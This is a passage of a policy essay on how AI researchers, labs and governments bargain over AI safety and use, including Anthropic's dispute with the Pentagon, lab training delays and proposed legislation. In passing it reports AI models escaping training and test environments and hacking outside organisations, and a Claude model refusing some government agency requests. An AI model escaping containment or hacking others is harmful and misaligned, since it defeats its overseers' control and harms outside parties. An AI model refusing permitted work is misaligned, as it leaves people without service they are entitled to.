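- directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security;
- the limit on investors' returns is gone.

The nonprofit kept control, but in a weaker form than the founders had described. How much that control matters depends largely on whether the foundation would ever overrule the company, and the two boards had nearly the same members when the new structure began.

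Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had given the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars, sued to stop the conversion. He argued that OpenAI had taken his money on a promise to remain a charity. OpenAI denied making that bargain and said he was trying to hold back a competitor of his own AI company. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. She thought it was a toss-up whether Musk's donations had come with an enforceable promise. OpenAI completed the restructuring before the case came to trial, so a private donor's lawsuit restrained it much less than the attorneys general did.

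### Anthropic's safety policy and trust

Several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting a trust described below, and outsiders could only criticise its decision.

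In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a promise to report regularly on the risks of its models and publish a plan for reducing them. It said it would consider delaying a model mainly if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This was essentially the competition view, that a lab which stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. Critics could fairly say that a promise to pause is worth little if the company drops it once pausing becomes difficult. The promise had never been unconditional, though, because the earlier policy let Anthropic relax its standards if a rival pressed ahead without similar safeguards.

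Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to change. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, and in 2026 the directors they had chosen became a majority of the board. However, shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if they are nearly unanimous. The company designed this as a safeguard in case the trust worked badly, but it also gives investors final authority over the trust.

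On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The sale raised about $81 billion, and the Associated Press called it the biggest ever. Public shareholders may press for profit, and the company may find it harder to refuse them than a few investors who knew its aims. But the listing made one legal duty easier to enforce. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, where it is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over this duty. While Anthropic was private, they needed 2 per cent of its shares, worth about $19 billion at its May 2026 valuation. Now that it is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough.

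A court would still be unlikely to overrule directors who had considered the matter carefully and had nothing personal to gain. The duty mainly protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit, and does little to make other directors do so.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled over what a customer could do with Anthropic's product. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. Their terms of use allowed some things forbidden to other customers, including offensive cyber operations, but "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The most detailed account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

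Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. If it discovered a breach, it could go to court or refuse to supply the next model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

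On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto. He gave Anthropic three days. If it refused, he would either label it a *supply chain risk*, treating it as a danger to national security and shutting it out of military systems, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

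Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In March Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

On 26 March the California court suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations while it considered the case, and on 27 August it ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both the majority and the dissent.

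| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law first passed in 2010 | A supply chain law of 2018 |
| Who counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Largely because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
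| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The Pentagon's best argument was that a future version of Claude might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, because Anthropic trains its judgments about acceptable use into each model. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or "kill switch", and the appeals court answered that the Pentagon could not use systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant under the 2018 law. Officials also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

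Judge Lin found the same fears unconvincing. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who was in the majority in Washington, calling the technology "a fundamental black box", but that would be a reason to distrust every supplier. The Pentagon's worry about refusals had some basis. An ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control in 2025, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

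The two courts also disagreed about what the government would have done if Anthropic had refused in private. Government lawyers pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the penalties came only after Anthropic refused. Lin replied that the limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, and that Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei criticised the Pentagon's demand in public. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

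Both sides are probably partly right. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to choose. It explains much less well why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. That looks more like a warning to other companies.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the ruling would serve as such a warning. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion, and said that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports the opposite of her position, apparently by mistake.) Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*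 (2026) quotes the company's claim that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Meanwhile, the California ruling protected Anthropic's business with civilian agencies, and the Washington ruling kept it out of the Pentagon's systems.

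The rest of the government did not treat the company as dangerous. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. In September the company was still expanding what it offered government customers, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

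Anthropic therefore kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon turned to companies that had accepted broader terms, so the limits may not have prevented any of the uses Anthropic objected to. Anthropic's refusal to drop them did make the Pentagon's demand public.

### Did the government make Anthropic withdraw its models?

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. The order in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, because it could not check users' nationality in real time and so cut off everyone, as it later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg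 Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order, and describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The government feared that hostile users could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen the technique used to find only a few minor software flaws, which researchers already knew about and other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. (The standoff lasted nearly three weeks.)

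Bove also cites a report that Amodei had earlier resisted a request to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors would not have liked the risk that the government could switch off its products. The stated reason for the order was unrelated to autonomous weapons or surveillance, and the company did not give up its limits on either to get the models back. But the government got more cooperation in under three weeks than it could easily have got by asking.

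### Promises and statutes

The promises differ in who could enforce them and in whether the party that made them could also change them.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Could the promiser change it alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto's insulin patent | The university, through the courts | No, once it had licensed manufacturers | Held until it expired |
| DeepMind's 2014 terms | DeepMind's founders | In practice, yes | Lapsed |
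| Google's weapons pledge | Google | Yes | Removed in 2025 |
| OpenAI's control by a nonprofit | Two attorneys general | No | Survived, weakened |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic's board | Yes | Replaced in 2026 |
| Anthropic's military limits | Anthropic, by refusing to supply | Yes | Kept, at the cost of the contract |

Both commitments that had an outside enforcer survived. Six well-known cases cannot establish a rule, though, and the last row is an exception, since Anthropic kept its military limits even though it could have dropped them at any time. It helped that the limits were narrow, so anyone could tell whether the company had given in, and that keeping them only required refusing to sign. Amodei had also defended them in public, which made a retreat embarrassing. And Anthropic had many other customers, although it told the California court that the government's measures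 could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Keeping its promise to pause would have cost much more, because pausing would have put the whole business at risk.

Part of the case for AI legislation is that a statute has an enforcer from the start and binds rivals too. Cambridge's ordinance on recombinant DNA, for example, bound every laboratory in the city. Google and Anthropic both gave competition as a reason for changing their promises, and a company could less easily make that argument if its competitors had to obey the same rule.

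Statutes also have gaps, and the government usually decides how to fill them. Congress passed the 2018 law to protect federal supply chains, and two judges found that it also covered an American company that had openly refused a contract term. A government can also exempt itself, as Congress exempted federal agencies from the lie-detector law of 1988. The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it is a departmental directive, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

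## How far does the record apply to AI?

In most of the older cases, the scientists worked for governments or universities and owned no part of what they made. AI researchers mostly work for companies, many hold shares in them, and a few run them. The older cases are a good guide to AI only if the conditions that gave scientists or patrons more influence still exist.

### The argument over nuclear history

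Writers on AI policy often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons. These works generally acknowledge that the two technologies differ a good deal. Private companies lead AI research, whereas governments took charge of nuclear work early. AI is software, which inspectors cannot easily find or count, and it is changing much faster. No event has yet produced the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that Hiroshima produced about the bomb's.

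Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because people often use it for purposes that don't require a close resemblance. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, study failures such as the Baruch plan, and point out that governments once seriously discussed international control of a technology, which makes similar proposals for AI sound less eccentric. This is a good defence of using the comparison as a source of ideas. It does less to justify using it to predict who will get their way, because that requires the cases to be alike in whatever gave each side its power.

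Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is more critical of the comparison, which she points out has entered official language. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and the energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She accepts the comparison in one respect, which is that the US president alone can order a nuclear attack and the head of a frontier lab can likewise make a decision that affects millions of people. But the harm from a released model comes later, through people who misuse it, and the nuclear world has no equivalent of releasing a general-purpose tool to the public.

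Her objection matters for how much leverage governments have over AI. Truman could stop the atomic attacks with one order because his government held every bomb, but nobody can recall a model once outsiders have copied it. Governments still have some power over models that stay on a company's own computers, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when it had to withdraw two of them.

Posner argues in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that AI researchers are raising alarms similar to those of the bomb's builders, who understood its risks better than anyone but lacked the authority to impose limits. This describes Chicago in 1945 well. It is less accurate for 1940, when Szilard could still withhold his results, and for Los Alamos, where many people hardly discussed the dangers. The parallel is also closer for AI companies' employees than for their founders, some of whom are raising the alarm but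 have the authority that Szilard lacked in 1945.

### Six conditions that affect leverage

The table compares frontier AI with the atomic bomb and with recombinant DNA, where scientists had more success.

| Condition | Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | One government | Mainly the NIH | Investors and customers, including governments |
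| How scarce the experts are | Scarce as a group, but most individuals replaceable | Few capable laboratories, nearly all willing to pause | A few leaders very scarce, most staff less so |
| Who owns the equipment | The government | Universities | The labs and the companies that rent computers to them |
| Researchers' financial stake | Wages | Wages, for nearly all | Wages and often shares |
| How soon rivals catch up | Four years | Months | Months or less |
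| Where harm comes from | Deliberate use | Accidental escape | Both |

Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to spending so much on computing that they have to keep growing to meet those commitments, whatever their founders intended. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, estimated from their latest sales that in November 2026 Anthropic's annual revenue was about $81 billion and OpenAI's about $70 billion. Anthropic had committed to spending $895 billion on computing and OpenAI $750 billion, in each case roughly eleven times the company's annual revenue.

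Industry's share of AI research depends on what one counts. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), found that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024, though universities still led in the most highly cited papers. Academics therefore have some influence over which ideas people pursue but little over the design of the biggest systems. A researcher who moves from a frontier lab to a university loses access to the computers needed to train such a system.

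Employees who own shares have a reason to oppose any protest effective enough to slow their company down, because it would lower the value of those shares. OpenAI's staff may have opposed such a protest for this reason in 2023, when they were about to sell theirs. One engineer's refusal would hardly change the share price, so that engineer would lose little beyond the job and any shares not yet received. But someone who has already sold shares may be rich enough to resign.

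When rival companies' models are close in capability, managers have good reason to fear a delay, but they also have more reason to fear losing a leading researcher to a competitor. Parekh gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models the same score, 174, on an index that combines many tests.

The last row of the table may matter most. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had escaped from training environments and hacked outside organisations. Neither the companies nor their researchers want this to happen, so a warning about it resembles an engineer's report of a fault. Meselson succeeded similarly on toxins by showing that the weapons worked against the government's own aims. Researchers who object to surveillance or military targeting cannot argue this way, because the customer wants those uses.

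If this is right, AI researchers are more likely to succeed when they warn about losing control of a model than when they object to a customer. Events in 2026 so far fit this pattern. Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon despite its employees' protests, while OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training over safety and security. But these are only a few decisions in one year, and both delays were short.

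### Surveillance and computer vision

Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, is old enough for researchers to compare what its scientists said they were doing with how others used their work. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023; final version in *Nature*, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers presented at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They searched the patents for words that indicate surveillance.

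Among papers cited by patents, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50 per cent in the 1990s to 79 per cent in the 2010s. The number of these papers grew from about 330 to about 1,840, while the number cited only by other kinds of patent grew from about 330 to about 490. The pattern held across the field and did not depend on a few institutions that specialised in surveillance.

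Kalluri and colleagues also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. According to a press release from Nature Asia, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about people. In the 2023 version of their study, 35 per cent of the papers dealt with parts of the body, most often faces, and another 36 per cent with whole bodies.

For this close reading, the researchers relied on what authors stated in their own documents. One paper listed "people monitoring in public areas" among its applications. Such statements are good evidence against the idea that outsiders simply misused innocent research, and they support the view that many scientists shared their patrons' aims. They are not conclusive, because authors may mention security to make their work sound useful, as physicists did when they asked for money during the Cold War. Vague language can also understate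 the link to surveillance. Many papers call people "objects", so a reader may not realise that the method is for watching them.

The keyword search probably overstates the amount of surveillance. A patent lawyer may list surveillance among many possible uses, and companies never build many of the things they patent. The category of human data is also broad, since it includes a method for recognising objects in a picture of an office. The study also doesn't show what research other funders would have produced. That would require comparing papers on the same subject from the same year whose authors had military, commercial or civilian grants.

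### Open letters

Researchers who want to change the course of AI have often begun by signing public statements. In 2015, several thousand AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. Ten years later, no treaty banned them. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the letter, in 2025 defended Google's decision to drop its list of forbidden uses of AI.

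In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The labs carried on, and according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, today's systems are much more powerful than the original GPT-4. In 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. Few of the signatories could have stopped the work by refusing to do it.

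A July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was different because its signatories worked at the labs. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 of them. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development across all the leading companies, but did not ask for a slowdown at that point.

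The best argument for such a letter is that rivals can learn about one another from it. A lab may hold back if it thinks the others probably will, like the state that wants a weapon only if its rival is getting one. Signatures from several labs could make a lab more confident that the others will hold back. Within a week, Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, endorsed the letter in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival labs.

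But signing required little sacrifice, so it was weak evidence of what a lab would do. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) treats the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance about rivals would not help. The letter's effect is also hard to separate from that of the escaped models. Gottheimer mentioned the escapes before the letter. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects Altman's change of tone with security disclosures, resignations and former researchers' warnings. The letter probably gave politicians a specific request when the escapes had already made them want one.

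### Founding or joining a frontier lab

Burja and Lerangis's advice to become the decision-maker is the main argument for founding a lab. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, a delay that an employee at another company could only have petitioned for. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the delay was at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it.

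OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Neither waited for the other to agree, which counts against the strictest form of the competition view. A lab can evidently withstand a delay of some weeks, though this is little evidence about whether it could withstand a year.

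Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. If it trained three such models a year, the waits would total 42 days, during which it could keep using the previous model. Amodei presented the rule as a small first step.

The strongest objection is that every new lab is another competitor. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which Stafford and colleagues found particular dangers when competitors are closely matched. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the two companies are now level. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have had a longer lead and used it to be careful, or it might have faced less pressure to take safety seriously. Google might also have taken Anthropic's place as a close competitor. Nobody has good evidence on which is most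 likely, so the founders' good intentions do not show whether founding the company helped.

Someone who joins an existing lab may also find that colleagues want different things. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support but was still at the company. Lotz describes a report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejected that idea and disputed the report. A researcher who joins a lab because of a founder's stated aim may therefore end up working towards someone else's aim.

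### Building safety into the design

Researchers can also try to make the technology itself safer, whoever controls it. Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on its developers' choices, such as which safeguards they add and how they test them. A safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon applies to every customer, so the developer does not have to persuade each one separately. The internet is an encouraging precedent, because its designers' protocols outlasted government funding. If a safe method also makes a model more useful, rivals will have their own reasons to copy it.

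But whoever owns a model can usually change its design, as Google may have to do under its agreement with the Pentagon. Design is much better at preventing harms the patron also wants to avoid, such as a model escaping, than at preventing a use the patron is paying for.

A safer design can also increase total risk. In Hatz's summary, Stafford and colleagues found that investment in safety sometimes encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of a serious accident by 40 per cent for each task a model performs, and the company responds by giving the model twice as many tasks. The expected number of accidents rises by 20 per cent, since 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Safety researchers would have done what they intended and still made accidents more common. They can avoid this only if they have some say over how the company uses the improvement.

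### OpenAI's proposed limits

The labs could reduce the pressure to release early by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed such limits on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

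Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken before the model is trained to act as an assistant. The model gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If that probability rose to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4.

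Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures and acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Because OpenAI gave up some secrecy to support its proposal, the proposal is better evidence of its intentions than a signature on a letter.

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it takes no account of *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Labs could also easily game the measure, and a limit on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

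Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tried to estimate how much this would matter, using models whose weights anyone can download. For every ten points a year that the best of these models gained on a general index of ability, models with the same perplexity gained about five, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 7.5. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, and would probably slow it by less, since companies would put more effort into whatever the cap left out. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading labs' private models.

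Altman and Brockman also left out what would make a limit binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Without a checker, a lab would have only its reputation as a reason to comply.

The proposed cap on ability has one advantage over the Baruch plan of 1946. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected that plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Slower rivals would have less reason to see a cap as a trap, because it would let them catch up with the leaders. The leaders would give up more, which may be why they want everyone's agreement first.

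### Seeking law

A law could supply the checker and the penalty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI that were before Congress or in draft by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main power |
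|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, liability, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the labs' employees asked for in July. It would let the regulator limit the growth of a model's capabilities or of the resources that go into developing it, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The employees may deserve some credit, since lawmakers wrote the bill four months after the letter, but the bill also followed the escaped models.

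A law would bind rivals too, and AI researchers are well placed to ask for one. Like the physicists who lobbied for a civilian atomic agency in 1945, they can explain a subject that few members of Congress understand.

The main weakness of legislation is that it is slow. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their training plans in the last four months of 2026. Bills are also hard to pass. None of the eleven in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September. The original FRONTIER Act had support from both parties and would have set uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version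 would leave stronger state laws in place, but the original's Republican co-leader has not formally joined it.

Companies can also spend money to weaken a law. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI executives were leading efforts behind a political committee, Leading the Future, that lobbies for policies the industry likes, and that Brockman, one of the two men who proposed the limits in November, was a major donor. OpenAI has since supported four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments, and it also wants the labs to develop voluntary standards "with or without government support". The test of its position will be whether it backs a federal bill with penalties when Congress is close to a vote.

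Some lawmakers doubt that statutes will be enough. In a September statement (New York State Assembly, 2026), the legislators who led the writing of three state AI laws called on the labs to agree on a framework for slowing down. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The labs' employees, by contrast, had asked the government to act.

An American law would not bind Chinese companies either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would limit the total number of calculations used to train a model, prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Hatz notes that chips, like uranium, are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, which helps with tracking them. But chips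 give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can copy the model. The political obstacle may be larger. In Boudreaux and colleagues' account, the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each could destroy the other, and China and the United States do not yet share a similar view of AI.

### Leverage when AI does the research

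Researchers can bargain with a lab because it needs their work, but AI may change that. Anthropic's 14-day rule is necessary only because the company uses its models to help develop the next ones.

In the earlier model of refusal, the company loses *s*(1 − *r*) of the work, where *s* is the share of researchers who refuse and *r* is the share of those it can replace. If AI does a share *a* of the work without needing those researchers, the loss falls to (1 − *a*)*s*(1 − *r*). When AI does four-fifths of the work, the 27 per cent loss in the earlier example falls to 5.4 per cent.

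This assumes that the AI keeps working when people leave. If each researcher supervises a group of AI agents that cannot work properly alone, the agents' work stops when the researcher leaves, and the loss is still 27 per cent. A few supervisors could then have more leverage than a large research staff had before. Automation would weaken researchers as a group only if AI could also choose the problems and judge the results, or if managers could easily find other people to do this.

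If companies stopped making very large offers to leading researchers while their research continued to speed up, that would suggest they needed those people less. High pay is harder to interpret, because a company may want to keep someone away from a rival. A better test would be to compare teams that lost senior staff with similar teams that did not, and see whether the difference in their output shrinks as they use more AI. DeepMind's staff departures in August 2026 would be a poor test, because the lab already had other problems.

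A lab could run a cleaner test by choosing half of its research teams at random and taking a few senior people off each one for a month. If those teams did nearly as well as the others, the lab would learn that a threat by senior people to resign was weak. It would have little reason to publish the result.

Researchers also have leverage because they know what happens inside a lab. Lawmakers and journalists listen to people who resign, even when the lab can easily replace their labour. Researchers could lose this leverage too if AI does so much of the research that they no longer understand it. A legal requirement for human oversight, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, might slow that loss, because a lab that must keep competent people in charge of its research still needs some of them to agree to do it.
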